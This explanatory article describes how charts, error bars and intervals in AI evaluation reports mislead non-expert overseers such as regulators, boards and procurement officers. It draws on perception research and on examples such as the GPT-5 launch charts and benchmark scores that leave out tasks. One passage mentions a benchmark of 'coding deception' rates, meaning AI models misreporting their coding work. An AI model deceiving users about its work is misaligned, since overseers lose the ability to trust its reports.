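# How the display of AI model evidence misleads non-expert overseers and regulators

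## What overseers are shown, and how the same numbers can lead to different decisions

Overseeing an AI system means deciding whether it may be sold, used in a public service or kept running, and monitoring it once it is in use. Much of this work falls to people who are not AI specialists. Staff at a regulator judge whether a company has met its legal duties, and legislators decide what those duties should be. Procurement officers choose systems for hospitals or tax offices, company boards approve releases, and lay reviewers sit on ethics panels and public advisory groups. The term "overseer" covers all of these people.

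Few overseers test models themselves. Most rely on model evidence, meaning any result offered to show what a model can do or how safe it is. Whoever supplies the evidence usually picks its display format, such as a bar chart, table, rating, heatmap or paragraph. The same result, 3 failures in 200 tests, can appear as a short red bar, as "98.5% safe", as a B grade or as a sentence on page 140. A misreading occurs when the format leaves many readers with a false belief, which can happen even when every number on the page is correct.

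Overseers see evidence about AI models in six main forms. Score charts, usually bar charts, compare models on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. Trend lines plot these scores, or some other measure of ability, over time. Failure rates measure how often a model does something harmful or wrong. Ratings, grades and rankings combine many results into one mark. Explanation displays are pictures or texts that developers offer as the reason for a model's output, and they often sit beside live dashboards, which supervisors use to watch a system at work. Full reports include all of this evidence, sometimes over hundreds of pages, and open with a summary that may be the only part a busy legislator reads.

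A reader can go wrong with any of these displays by misreading a value, drawing the wrong conclusion from the right value, or being too sure of a conclusion that may well be true. Suppose a bar chart shows that one model refuses 92% of harmful requests and another refuses 88%. One board member misreads the shorter bar as 80%. A second reads both values correctly but concludes that the first model is the safer choice for a children's helpline, although none of the test requests resembled anything a child would ask. A third treats it as settled that the first model refuses more often, although the gap is only two answers out of fifty.

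These errors need different fixes. Printing the number above each bar nearly stops readers from getting the value wrong, but it leaves the other two errors unchanged. The errors also need different tests, because a reader who is far too confident can still answer every factual question about the chart correctly.

### Reading values off a chart

Graphical perception is the study of how accurately people read quantities from graphs, and it deals mostly with misread values. Its standard task comes from *Graphical Perception* (Cleveland and McGill, 1984), which reports two experiments, each with usable answers from 51 people. In the first, people saw 50 bar charts, each with dots marking two bars or bar segments. They named the smaller of the two and estimated at a glance what percentage it was of the larger. In some charts, both stood on a shared baseline, so people could compare the positions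 of their tops on one scale. In others, the segments started at different heights inside stacked bars, so people could compare only their lengths. The second experiment compared pie charts with bar charts of the same numbers, to test judgements of angle against judgements of position.

Cleveland and McGill scored each answer as log₂(|judged percentage − true percentage| + 1/8). Each extra unit means roughly double the error, and the 1/8 keeps the score finite when an answer is exactly right. Position judgements were 1.4 to 2.5 times as accurate as length judgements and almost twice as accurate as angle judgements. In percentage points, the typical error ranged from about 2.5 for the easiest position judgement to about 6.5 for the hardest length judgement. It was about 4 for pie charts and 2 for the matching bar charts.

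Large errors differed more between chart types than average errors did. Errors of about 16 points or more made up only 5% of judgements in each experiment, but they were 5.3 times as common with length as with position, and 7.3 times as common with angle as with position. People also tended to err in the same direction, guessing too low with lengths and angles when the true figure was between about 25% and 50%. Averaging a committee's estimates would not remove an error that all its members share. A technical adviser would not obviously help either, because Cleveland and McGill detected no difference in accuracy between technically trained staff and people without such experience. They found this unsurprising, since the task required only very basic everyday judgements.

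A quarter of a century later, Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the bar-chart experiment on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people are paid to do small tasks. Fifty people judged each chart. They again judged position more accurately than length, although the length judgements were somewhat better than in the original. Heer and Bostock then added pie slices and circles to the same task. Judgements of circles were less accurate than those of slices, and both were less accurate than judgements of position. Angle judgements were no worse than length judgements, although theory had predicted they would be. Cleveland and McGill's follow-up, *An experiment in graphical perception*, did find length ahead of angle, with area last. So in the usual ranking of position, length, angle and area, the first and last places are well supported, but the order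 of length and angle is less certain.

Readers judge area poorly because perceived size grows more slowly than actual area. Perceived size p grows with actual size a roughly as p = kaᵅ. The exponent α is close to 1 for length, so a bar twice as long looks about twice as long, but it is smaller for area. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, had 105 online workers judge single squares against the largest possible square and fitted an exponent of 0.424. On that curve, four times the area looks less than twice as large. A bubble chart of safety incidents would therefore make the gap between the worst developer and the others look smaller than it is.

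Errors of two to six points are large when two models differ by three. But Cleveland and McGill left most tick marks and labels off their axes to study quick visual judgement, and they acknowledged having no proof that their results held outside the laboratory. Readers should make much smaller errors with a chart that prints its values.

The ranking is also an average over people. Davis, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks of Ranking*, collected 130,800 judgements from 109 online participants. People did best with bars on average, but 20–25% consistently did better with some other chart. The expected differences between people (1.5 to 3 points) were larger than those between pie, bubble and stacked-bar charts (1 to 1.5). *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels* (2021) challenges extending the ranking from two values to many. Its participants reproduced sets of two, four or eight values.

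Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, want researchers to stop running such studies. They argue that people seldom decode single values. Instead, people look for a pattern in the whole image, and that pattern depends on the data and on small design choices as much as on the type of chart. In one pair of experiments they cite, the best colour scheme for finding the odd map out depended on whether that map differed in a local feature or in its overall distribution. This objection is weaker for a score chart, where a legislator does compare two bars, than for a trend line or a heatmap.

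### How a format experiment works

Testing whether people can read a number correctly doesn't show how they will act on it, so researchers who study decisions use a different design. They present the same data in different displays and randomly assign people to see one of them. *Graphical Depiction of Statistical Information Improves Gambling-Related Judgments* states the norm behind this design, which is that the way numbers appear should not influence the decisions people base on them. If the groups' decisions differ by more than chance can easily explain, the display is responsible.

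Some experiments show each person only one format. Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015), in *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, randomised British doctors to one of four presentations of a diagnostic test: a text summary, two kinds of probability chart, or a tree of natural frequencies, which are probabilities stated as counts of cases, such as 9 in 1,000. The disease, "Green syndrome", was fictitious, so the doctors could not rely on experience of it. Other experiments show everyone all the formats in random order. This requires fewer people, because each person's responses can be compared across formats, but seeing one format may affect how someone interprets a later one.

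Ben-Shlomo and colleagues measured both whether doctors could work out the probability of disease after a test result and whether they would treat the patient or investigate further. Measuring both matters because a format can change one without the other. Preference for a format is a third outcome and can't substitute for either. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, a systematic review of health research by Ancker, Benda and colleagues, found that several formats change how large a probability seems, including "1 in X" and icon pictures that show only the people affected. It found far weaker evidence that presenting numbers differently changes behaviour, or even intentions.

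### Thirty-four physicians and one set of results

Doctors running a clinical trial look informally at its results while patients are still joining. If one treatment seems clearly better, they may stop the trial for an unplanned statistical analysis, since it is hard to justify giving more patients the worse one. A regulator with early safety data on a product already in use faces a similar choice.

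In *Influence of data display formats on physician investigators' decisions*, Elting, Martin and colleagues (1999) asked 34 physicians who conducted cancer trials at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas whether to stop a trial for analysis. Each physician saw a table, a pie chart, a stacked bar graph and an icon display with one block per patient, in random order. All four displays showed the same hypothetical data, though the researchers told the physicians that they came from four unrelated trials. In groups of 50 and 60 patients, 88% responded to one treatment and 62% to the other. Only the label on the better treatment varied, between "conventional" and "investigational". The difference in response was statistically significant (P = 0.002), although the displays didn't include the P value, and the researchers counted stopping for analysis as the correct decision in every case.

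| Display format | Correct decisions | Physicians who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Icon display | 82% | 0 |
| Table | 68% | 21 |
| Pie chart | 56% | 5 |
| Bar graph | 56% | 8 |

The paper's abstract gives 43% for bar graphs, but its text gives 56%, and only 56% fits its other totals. Physicians spent about the same time on every format, averaging 34 to 37 seconds. None remarked that the data were alike, and six volunteered that the data were so different that comparing the displays was meaningless.

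Nobody preferred the icons, and eight physicians expressed considerable contempt for them. This is a problem for anyone who designs displays by asking readers what they like.

The 68% for tables combines results from two versions, again assigned at random: one showed response rates and the other showed failure rates. With failure rates, 93% of physicians decided correctly, compared with 47% with response rates. The failure-rate table therefore did better than the icons, while the response-rate table did worse than the pies. Changing which rate was printed affected more decisions than any change of chart. However, the choice of rate cannot explain why pies and bars did poorly, because they showed both failures and responses.

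The sample was only 34 physicians, so each one accounts for about three percentage points. The gap between icons and tables comes to five physicians, which chance could explain (P = 0.17). The gap between icons and the two charts is less likely to be due to chance (P = 0.03). All the participants worked at one hospital, and they were observed while they assessed data on invented patients. A more serious weakness is that stopping was always the right answer, so a display that led every physician to stop every trial would have scored 100%. Elting and colleagues acknowledge that they could not examine whether icons make people overreact to unimportant differences. They also grant that a careful investigator might refuse on principle to stop a trial after a single look at the data.

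The study recorded the physicians' decisions, times, preferences and comments. It did not measure how accurately they read the rates or how sure they were, so it cannot fully separate the three errors. But the table printed the rates as numbers, so the physicians who decided wrongly when using it had probably drawn the wrong conclusion from the right value.

Most later studies tested the public, not officials. *Evidence-based risk communication* (2014), a systematic review, covered only studies of patients or healthy volunteers. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* describes two randomised experiments on that group. The recent chart-reading studies relied on online workers, and only a few format experiments have recruited officials. Cleveland and McGill's comparison of technical and non-technical readers gives some reason to expect that officials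 misjudge pie slices in much the same way as other people. Findings about decisions are harder to apply to officials, because a regulator has legal duties, colleagues and advisers that a patient filling in an online survey does not.

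## Comparing model scores on a bar chart

Cleveland and McGill found that readers judge bars on a shared baseline more accurately than pie slices, but this helps only if the designer drew the bars to scale. Before comparing any models, an overseer can check the scale by finding what the vertical axis measures and where it starts, then reading the printed numbers and checking that the bar heights match them. The overseer can then ask what each bar leaves out, such as skipped questions or extra attempts. The scale checks need only the chart, but finding what was left out usually requires the footnotes and sometimes a question to the company.

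An overseer can't learn anything about AI from a bar chart that doesn't show what its bars measure. In early August 2026 Elon Musk posted such a chart on X with the comment "AI is a supersonic tsunami". Its bars grew from July 2023 to July 2026, but it had no vertical axis, so they could have stood for spending, users or test scores. Novak (2026), in *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk's AI Graph Means*, found a nearly identical chart in a post by the investor Paul Graham, who suggested it showed the revenue of a company he didn't name.

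The axis label should also show whether a taller bar is better. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), taller bars are better for coding scores but worse for factual error rates.

### Where the axis starts

A truncated axis is a vertical axis that does not start at zero. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix problems in real software, OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 and 69.1% for the older o3. If the axis starts at zero, GPT-5's bar is 8% taller than o3's. If it starts at 65, the bars show only the 9.9 and 4.1 points above 65, so GPT-5's bar is 2.4 times as tall as o3's.

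The statistician Edward Tufte's "lie factor" measures this exaggeration. It is the relative difference in the drawing divided by the relative difference in the data, so a faithful chart has a lie factor of 1. Here

lie factor = (5.8 / 4.1) ÷ (5.8 / 69.1) = 141% ÷ 8.4% ≈ 17.

The 5.8-point gap cancels out, leaving 69.1 / (69.1 − 65). So the lie factor for two bars depends only on the lower score and the value where the axis starts, and it rises steeply as those two values get closer.

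| Axis starts at | GPT-5's bar compared with o3's | Lie factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.08 times as tall | 1 |
| 50 | 1.3 times | 3.6 |
| 60 | 1.6 times | 7.6 |
| 65 | 2.4 times | 17 |

Readers judge differences to be larger when the y-axis is truncated. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reports three online experiments with 40, 32 and 25 paid participants. In the first, people looked at bar and line charts whose axes started at 0, 25% or 50%, and rated on a five-point scale how different the values were or how quickly they were changing. Ratings rose as more of the axis was cut off, and starting at 25% instead of 0 added 0.36 points on average. The effect was no smaller for line charts than for bar charts.

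Designers often mark a truncated axis with a visible break or fade out the bottoms of the bars. In the second experiment, neither technique significantly reduced the ratings. The sample was small and the result was borderline (p = 0.05), so these techniques may help a little, but an overseer shouldn't count on it.

The third experiment tested whether people were ignoring the axis labels. Participants had to type in the values of the first and last bars before giving their rating. The values they typed were roughly right, and heavier truncation did not make their estimates of the gap less accurate, but it still led them to rate the gap as more severe.

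Knowing about truncated axes gives readers little protection. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) found across five studies that 83.5% of participants saw differences as larger when the axis was truncated. The effect persisted after participants were taught about it, and skill with graphs did not predict its size. PhD students were susceptible too, although among those who had received no warning, students in quantitative fields were slightly less susceptible than those in the humanities. This is some of the closest evidence on expert readers, and it suggests that a regulator's own statisticians would not be immune.

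People can notice that an axis doesn't start at zero without seeing why it matters. *Debunking misleading graphs effectively* describes vocational students who thought aloud while reading such charts. Many took the axis as a given, and one just read out its labels, from 250 to 550. Only a few pointed out that the heights of the bars did not match the difference between the values.

Corrected charts seem to work better than warnings. In a survey of 130 students, *Debunking misleading graphs effectively* found that corrections reduced the misleading effect and made students less vulnerable to new charts of the same type. In the research behind Leiden University's *Misleading bar and pie charts* (2022), the best correction put the misleading graph next to an accurate one. An overseer who receives a truncated chart can redraw it with the axis starting at zero and compare the two.

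*Misleading graphs in context* (Driessen, Vos and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that appears to contradict all this. In it, 247 American adults saw a line graph of the growing population of an invented bird. Some read that the bird was endangered, others that it was damaging Denmark's ecosystem. The story moved people's opinion of the trend by 1.86 points on a five-point scale. The researchers concluded that truncating the graph's axis had no significant effect on opinions or on estimates of the increase.

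The conclusion about estimates is doubtful. The true increase was below 20%. People who saw the full axis guessed 17% to 22% on average, depending on the story, and people who saw the truncated one guessed 28% to 29%. This gap of about 9 points was statistically clear until Driessen and colleagues let the axis effect vary with graph literacy. The axis effect they then reported applies to a reader with a literacy score of zero. For a reader with an average score, the same analysis still gives a gap of about 9 points. So the axis did distort people's sense of the increase's size, but the story influenced their opinions far more. A company's press release may therefore influence opinions more than its choice of axis.

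An axis does not always need to start at zero. Correll and colleagues cite a temperature chart from the magazine *National Review*, whose axis started at 0°F and flattened global warming into an almost level line. They argue that no general rule can settle how big a difference should look, because that depends on how much the difference matters in its field. Suppose that one safety filter blocks 99.0% of dangerous requests and another blocks 99.9%. On a chart that starts at zero, the bars look almost identical, although the first filter lets through ten times as many dangerous requests. Truncating the axis would make the gap visible but exaggerate the difference in success rates. Plotting the percentage of dangerous requests that got through, 1% and 0.1%, shows the tenfold difference on an axis that starts at zero.

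Another option is to drop the bars. *Introducing hat graphs* points out that bars need a zero baseline because readers judge their length. The hat graph it proposes doesn't show values as bar lengths, so a designer who has decided what counts as a big effect can choose an axis range that makes small effects look small and big ones look big.

### Bars that readers treat as containers

Many AI results are averages, which bar charts show poorly. In *The Uniformity Fallacy*, Wilmer and Kerns asked people online to copy four bar graphs from psychology textbooks and to draw, for each bar, 20 dots showing the values behind the average. In 27% of the 520 usable drawings, all or most of the dots sat inside the bar, as if its tip marked the highest value instead of the average. An earlier study by the same researchers had found this error in one in five people. In 35% of the drawings, people made a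 different error by spreading the dots evenly instead of showing that extreme values are rarer. About half of the drawings contained at least one of the two errors.

This could matter a great deal for safety results. If a chart shows the average severity of a model's harmful answers as 3 out of 10, a board member who reads the end of the bar as the maximum will conclude that no answer was worse than 3, when some may have been 9s.

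Even people who avoid that error tend to think that a value inside the bar is more likely than one just beyond it. Reimann, in *Perception of means in bar charts*, found this "within-the-bar bias" after excluding everyone who had treated the tip as a limit. The bias can also change decisions. *the within the bar bias* (2023), a summary of experiments by Newman and Scholl, describes one where the average was always zero, but the bar either rose to it from −200 or fell to it from 200. Participants decided whether new tyres should have a higher or lower level of something called BTS. Those who saw the rising bar chose a higher level than people who saw no graph, and those who saw the falling bar chose a lower one.

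*Estimating Bar Graph Averages* found that adding confidence intervals, which show how precisely each average has been estimated, did not reduce the bias, but explicit instruction did. However, Reimann found that explaining that values can lie on both sides of the bar's tip helped only slightly. Kerns and Wilmer advise using a bar only for a single number, such as a count of hospital beds, according to Medical Xpress (2022). A benchmark pass rate is close to this kind of number because it is a count of solved tasks divided by a total. A dot for each answer would be better for showing severity scores, since their average is not this kind of number.

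### The GPT-5 launch charts

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a video that included two badly drawn bar charts. The first compared coding scores. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* describes bars of exactly the same height for o3's 69.1% and the older GPT-4o's 30.8%. GPT-5's score without extended reasoning, 52.8%, had a taller bar than o3's. A truncated axis can't explain this, because a higher number gets a taller bar wherever an ordinary axis starts. Checking the heights against the printed numbers would have caught the error immediately.

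The second chart covered "coding deception", where a lower rate is better. It gave GPT-5 a rate of 50% and o3 a rate of 47.4%, yet o3's bar was roughly three times as tall. This time the error was in GPT-5's number rather than the bars. OpenAI later posted a chart that put GPT-5's rate at 16.5%, about a third of o3's, which matches the original bars. Someone who trusted the original number would have thought GPT-5 slightly more deceptive than o3.

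When the numbers and bars on a chart don't match, readers know there is an error, but they can't tell which to believe without the underlying data. PC Gamer attributed the errors to incompetence, not conspiracy. The wrong deception figure supports that view, since it made OpenAI's new model look worse. OpenAI corrected the charts on its website but left the original video on YouTube.

### Bars that come from different tests

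The corrected coding chart had another problem. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but OpenAI's scores covered only 477. OpenAI published a list of the other 23 and explained that their solutions did not reliably pass on its infrastructure. Critics wondered whether omitting them had helped GPT-5 narrowly beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which had scored 74.5%.

GPT-5's 74.9% of 477 tasks is about 357 solved. If it had failed all 23 tasks OpenAI left out, its score on the full set would have been 71.5%, and if it had solved them all, 76.1%. Claude's 74.5% lies between the two, so we can't tell from these figures which model was better, even without considering whether such a small gap could be due to chance. GPT-5's lead over o3 is more certain, because OpenAI left out the same tasks for both. Even if GPT-5 had failed all 23 and o3 had solved them all, GPT-5 would still have led by 71.5% to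 70.5%.

Instructions and marking can differ too. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt telling it to check its solutions thoroughly, and said the same prompt had not helped o3. On another benchmark, Scale MultiChallenge, OpenAI replaced the standard AI grader because it often marked answers wrongly. The change may well have made the scores more accurate, but it made them harder to compare with other companies' results from the standard grader.

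A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets at each problem. One common method, "cons@64", gives a model 64 tries at each problem and takes its most frequent answer. This raises scores because correct answers are all the same, while wrong ones tend to differ. A model that is right on only 40% of its tries will still pass if no single wrong answer comes up as often. An article reposted by Kowatek describes a dispute over a chart from Musk's company xAI, which promoted its Grok 3 model as the "world's smartest AI". The chart left out the cons@64 score of OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, a mathematics test. On first attempts alone, both Grok 3 reasoning models scored below o3-mini-high. An xAI engineer replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, though those charts compared only OpenAI's own models.

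In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much such choices can change a score. They let six models resubmit answers and counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. Compared with first submissions, average scores rose by 6 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the models were told after each try whether they were right, and 9 when they were not. For comparison, GPT-5 led o3 by less than 6 points on the coding chart.

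McFadyen and colleagues also varied the budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes as it works. Raising the budget from the usual 64,000 to 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam added 12 points on average. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million on FrontierMath added about as much, though that estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, another coding test, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added just 0.3 points. The starting budget was already large, so an overseer can't assume that budget has little effect on coding scores in general. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports a gain of about 25% on two coding benchmarks, one of them SWE-Bench Pro, when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

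A bar chart can still be unfair when every model gets the same small computing budget. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones, so a tight limit can make a new model look closer to its predecessors than it is. About 8% of the tasks in one of AISI's cybersecurity test suites could be solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI therefore recommends reporting a curve of scores across budgets instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising where the test stopped, the final score is a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

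The part of the curve that matters depends on the decision. A hospital choosing an assistant needs the score at the amount it will actually spend. A regulator worried about cyberattacks needs the scores at the top end. McFadyen and colleagues note that this end shows what well-resourced actors could achieve, while the low end is more informative about misuse by people with little money.

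## Judging whether a score difference is real and large enough to matter

Luck affects scores even if two companies test their models on the same questions, with the same number of attempts and the same computing budget. A benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked, and a model can solve a problem on one try and fail it on the next. An overseer comparing two scores therefore needs to know how precisely the test measured each average. How much single outcomes vary around the average is a separate question, and it matters more to someone relying on the model for one particular job. Readers often assume that a precisely measured average means predictable results.

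### How precisely a benchmark measures a model

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the value that endless testing of the same kind would give. For a pass rate p on n questions,

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

GPT-5 solved 74.9% of 477 coding tasks, so the standard error of its score is √(0.749 × 0.251 / 477) = 0.0199, or about 2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 71.0% to 78.8%. If OpenAI repeated the test many times with fresh tasks of the same kind, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the model's true pass rate.

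Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% on 500 tasks has almost the same standard error, 1.95 points. The standard error of the gap between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here is 2.8 points. The gap is 0.4 points, so its 95% interval means GPT-5 could be anywhere from about five points worse than Claude to about six points better on tasks like these. Halving the interval takes four times as many tasks, and measuring the gap to within one point would take roughly 14,500 tasks per model.

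This calculation treats the two sets of tasks as unrelated, although nearly all of them were the same. Some tasks are hard for every model, so a test with an unusual number of them lowers both scores and has little effect on the gap. Comparing the models question by question removes this shared luck. Where both models pass or both fail, the difference is zero, so only their disagreements add uncertainty. When the gap is small, its standard error is close to

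√(share of tasks on which the models disagree / n).

Suppose the two models disagreed on 48 of 477 shared tasks, with GPT-5 alone solving 25 and Claude alone solving 23. The gap would still be 0.4 points, but the interval would run from −2.4 to +3.3, about half the previous width. If one model's success on a task were unrelated to the other's, they would disagree on about 38% of tasks, and the interval would be as wide as before. The two published averages aren't enough for this calculation, so an overseer has to ask the developer for each model's result on each task, or for the interval around the paired difference.

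The formula for a single score already allows for a model's inconsistency, as long as the model tries each task once. This inconsistency is considerable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by three models at SWE-bench Verified tasks. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's choice of words as predictable as possible. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

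Repeating each task reduces this kind of luck, but it can't make up for having few tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for models that work through a computer's command line, has only 89 tasks, and each system tries every task at least five times. *Terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, a forum post that reanalyses the results, points out that repeated tries at one task tend to turn out alike, so treating all 52,104 tries as independent would make the intervals half as wide as they should be. With correct intervals, 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were too close to separate, but only 23% of all 325 possible pairs were. An overseer can therefore learn little from the difference between second and third place, but a gap of twenty places probably reflects a real difference.

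A confidence interval also leaves out the effect of anything that stays the same throughout a test. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. In the forum post's analysis, Claude Opus 4.5's scores varied by 15 points across four scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps). A company that used only one setup would not detect either effect, however many tasks it added. The interval is therefore a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

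### What evaluators report

These methods are routine in other sciences but came late to AI testing. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply them to language models, for researchers with some training in statistics. In its running example, a team must choose between two models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought", using noisy results from mathematics and coding tests.

As of 2026, evaluators report uncertainty inconsistently. Terminal-Bench publishes confidence intervals with its rankings, and the checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a question about how evaluators allowed for uncertainty when comparing models. Yet most papers on AI agents report a score from one run per task, according to Bjarnason and colleagues. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) notes that scores for the most advanced models come mainly from the companies that built them, and that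 independent checks follow weeks or months later.

Some researchers clearly state the limits of a small test. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which tests the advice that models give, has only 35 responses per model in one category. It uses Wilson intervals, a version of the confidence interval that works better for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of 22.9% in that category (8 of 35 responses), for which the Wilson formula gives an interval from 12% to 39%. The paper advises readers to treat such figures as "ordinal rather than precise", meaning that the figures can rank the models but not show how far apart they are. Even the ranking may be unreliable, since two models with intervals this wide could easily be in the wrong order.

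An error bar on a chart does not help much if readers don't know what it stands for. Cumming, Fidler and Vaux, in *Error bars in experimental biology*, distinguish descriptive error bars, which show how spread out the data are, from inferential ones, which show how precise the estimated average is. Both look the same on a chart. In one review of *Nature Methods* articles from 2012, 49% of error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations and 5% had no explanation at all. A checklist for authors reproduced in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) therefore includes stating whether error bars show standard errors or standard deviations.

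The label on an error margin can also be wrong. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* fits a line to predict 34 models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a science test, from their coding scores. It reports a slope of 0.513 ± 0.08 and labels the ±0.08 a 95% confidence interval. But the reported correlation of 0.72 implies a standard error of about 0.09 and a 95% interval of about ±0.18. The ±0.08 is probably a standard error, which would make the slope look twice as precise as it is.

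### When error bars overlap

A difference between two scores can be real even when their error bars overlap, though many readers assume it isn't. GPT-5 and o3 are an example. By the formula above, o3's 69.1% has a 95% interval from 65.0% to 73.2%, which overlaps GPT-5's. But even if we treat the scores as independent, the 5.8-point gap between them has an interval from 0.1 to 11.5, which just excludes zero. Because both models were tested on the same 477 tasks, comparing their results task by task would probably make GPT-5's lead clearer.

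Two 95% intervals of equal length can overlap by more than a quarter of that length while the difference between the scores is still statistically significant at the usual threshold (p < 0.05). This means that if there were no real difference, a gap this large would appear less than one time in twenty. Standard error bars are only about half as long as 95% intervals, so the difference is significant only if there is a clear space between the bars.

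Researchers also misjudge differences shown with error bars. *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (Belia et al., 2005) reports a web study of researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine journals. They adjusted a figure showing two averages with error bars until they judged the difference to be just significant. The 473 responses suggested that many had severe misconceptions. They did not adequately distinguish confidence intervals from standard error bars, or appreciate that it matters whether the two averages come from separate groups or from the same people measured twice. Two models answering the same benchmark questions are like the same people measured twice, so the error bars around their separate scores are a poor guide to the difference between them.

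Readers can also wrongly conclude that there is no effect when an interval includes zero. Agarwal and colleagues, in *Crossing the null does not mean "no effect"*, gave 18 clinical cases to 109 internal medicine physicians at a Canadian university in early 2025. When the best estimate showed a benefit or harm, 81% to 98% of physicians recognised an effect if the interval excluded zero, but only 13% to 18% did if it included zero. The scoring is open to dispute, since the best answer for a very wide interval may be that nobody knows yet, but concluding that there is no effect is still a mistake. The forum post on Terminal-Bench makes the same mistake when it calls the pairs it could not separate "statistically equivalent".

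An overseer can avoid both errors by deciding in advance how large a gap would change the decision. Suppose a buyer would pay more for a model only if it scored at least five points higher. The interval of −5 to +6 between GPT-5 and Claude doesn't rule out a lead that large for GPT-5. The imagined paired interval of −2.4 to +3.3 does rule it out, so the buyer could choose on price. GPT-5's lead over o3 is probably real, but the interval of 0.1 to 11.5 leaves open whether it is big enough to pay for.

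Printing intervals does not guarantee that readers will reason this way. In *Presenting comparative study PRO results to clinicians and researchers*, Brundage, Blackford and colleagues (2017) showed line graphs of invented cancer trial results to 233 clinicians and 248 researchers. Participants were no more accurate at identifying which treatment did better when the graphs included confidence limits. Their odds of answering correctly were 0.71 times those for plain lines, with an interval from 0.47 to 1.07, so adding the limits may have made answers much less accurate or had almost no effect. Participants were less likely to rate graphs with confidence limits as clear than graphs that marked important differences with an asterisk.

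### When a precise average hides varied outcomes

A prediction interval is a range that should contain most individual outcomes. More data narrows a confidence interval, but a prediction interval stays wide if the outcomes themselves vary.

A prediction interval is useful for a batch of tasks, but not for a single task that can only pass or fail. If a model's true pass rate is 75% and a software team gives it 20 tasks like those in the benchmark, it will solve between 11 and 18 of them about 96% of the time. A team that expects 75% every week should be ready for results between 55% and 90%, even if the benchmark measured the average perfectly.

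Predictions about a single model are just as uncertain. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* fits a line that predicts a model's science score from its coding score, with a 95% prediction interval of ±16.2 points. For a model that scores 75% on coding, the line predicts about 85% on the science test, with a range from 69% to 101%, although the maximum possible score is 100%. That range is too wide for a regulator to excuse a company from the science test because its model did well on coding.

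*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman) tested what happens when readers see only one kind of interval. American online workers imagined competing for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars" by sliding a boulder across ice farther than an equally skilled opponent. They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Because individual slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, the special boulder would win only 57% of the time. Renting it was worth 17.5 Ice Dollars to someone who cared only about average winnings.

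Half of the charts showed 95% confidence intervals based on 1,000 slides, which extended about one metre on either side of each average and were far from overlapping. The others showed prediction intervals, which extended about 30 metres on either side and overlapped almost completely. Among the 1,743 people whose answers Hofman and colleagues analysed, those who saw confidence intervals offered 80 Ice Dollars on average and expected to win 86% of the time, while those who saw prediction intervals offered 50 and expected to win 67% of the time. When the caption described both intervals, the average offers were still 72 and 54, so the chart influenced people even when the text gave the missing information.

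The confidence-interval chart also had a much shorter vertical axis, which alone could have exaggerated the difference. A second experiment, with 1,830 people in the analysis, separated the two causes by adding a chart with confidence intervals on the longer axis. It also added an animation in which each frame showed one random slide of each boulder. The table gives the results for the same 4-metre difference.

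| Display | Average offer (fair price 17.5) | Spread of slides that people expected (true standard deviation 15.3 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 88 | about 11 m |
| Confidence intervals, longer axis | 70 | about 11 m |
| Prediction intervals | 52 | about 17.5 m |
| Animated slides | 49 | about 17.5 m |

Lengthening the axis halved the difference in offers between the two kinds of interval, but people still underestimated how much slides varied. People who saw confidence intervals also responded less to a bigger advantage. When the special boulder's true chance of winning rose from 57% to 76%, their estimates rose by only 3 points, partly because many were already close to 100%. Estimates rose by 10 points among people who saw prediction intervals or the animation.

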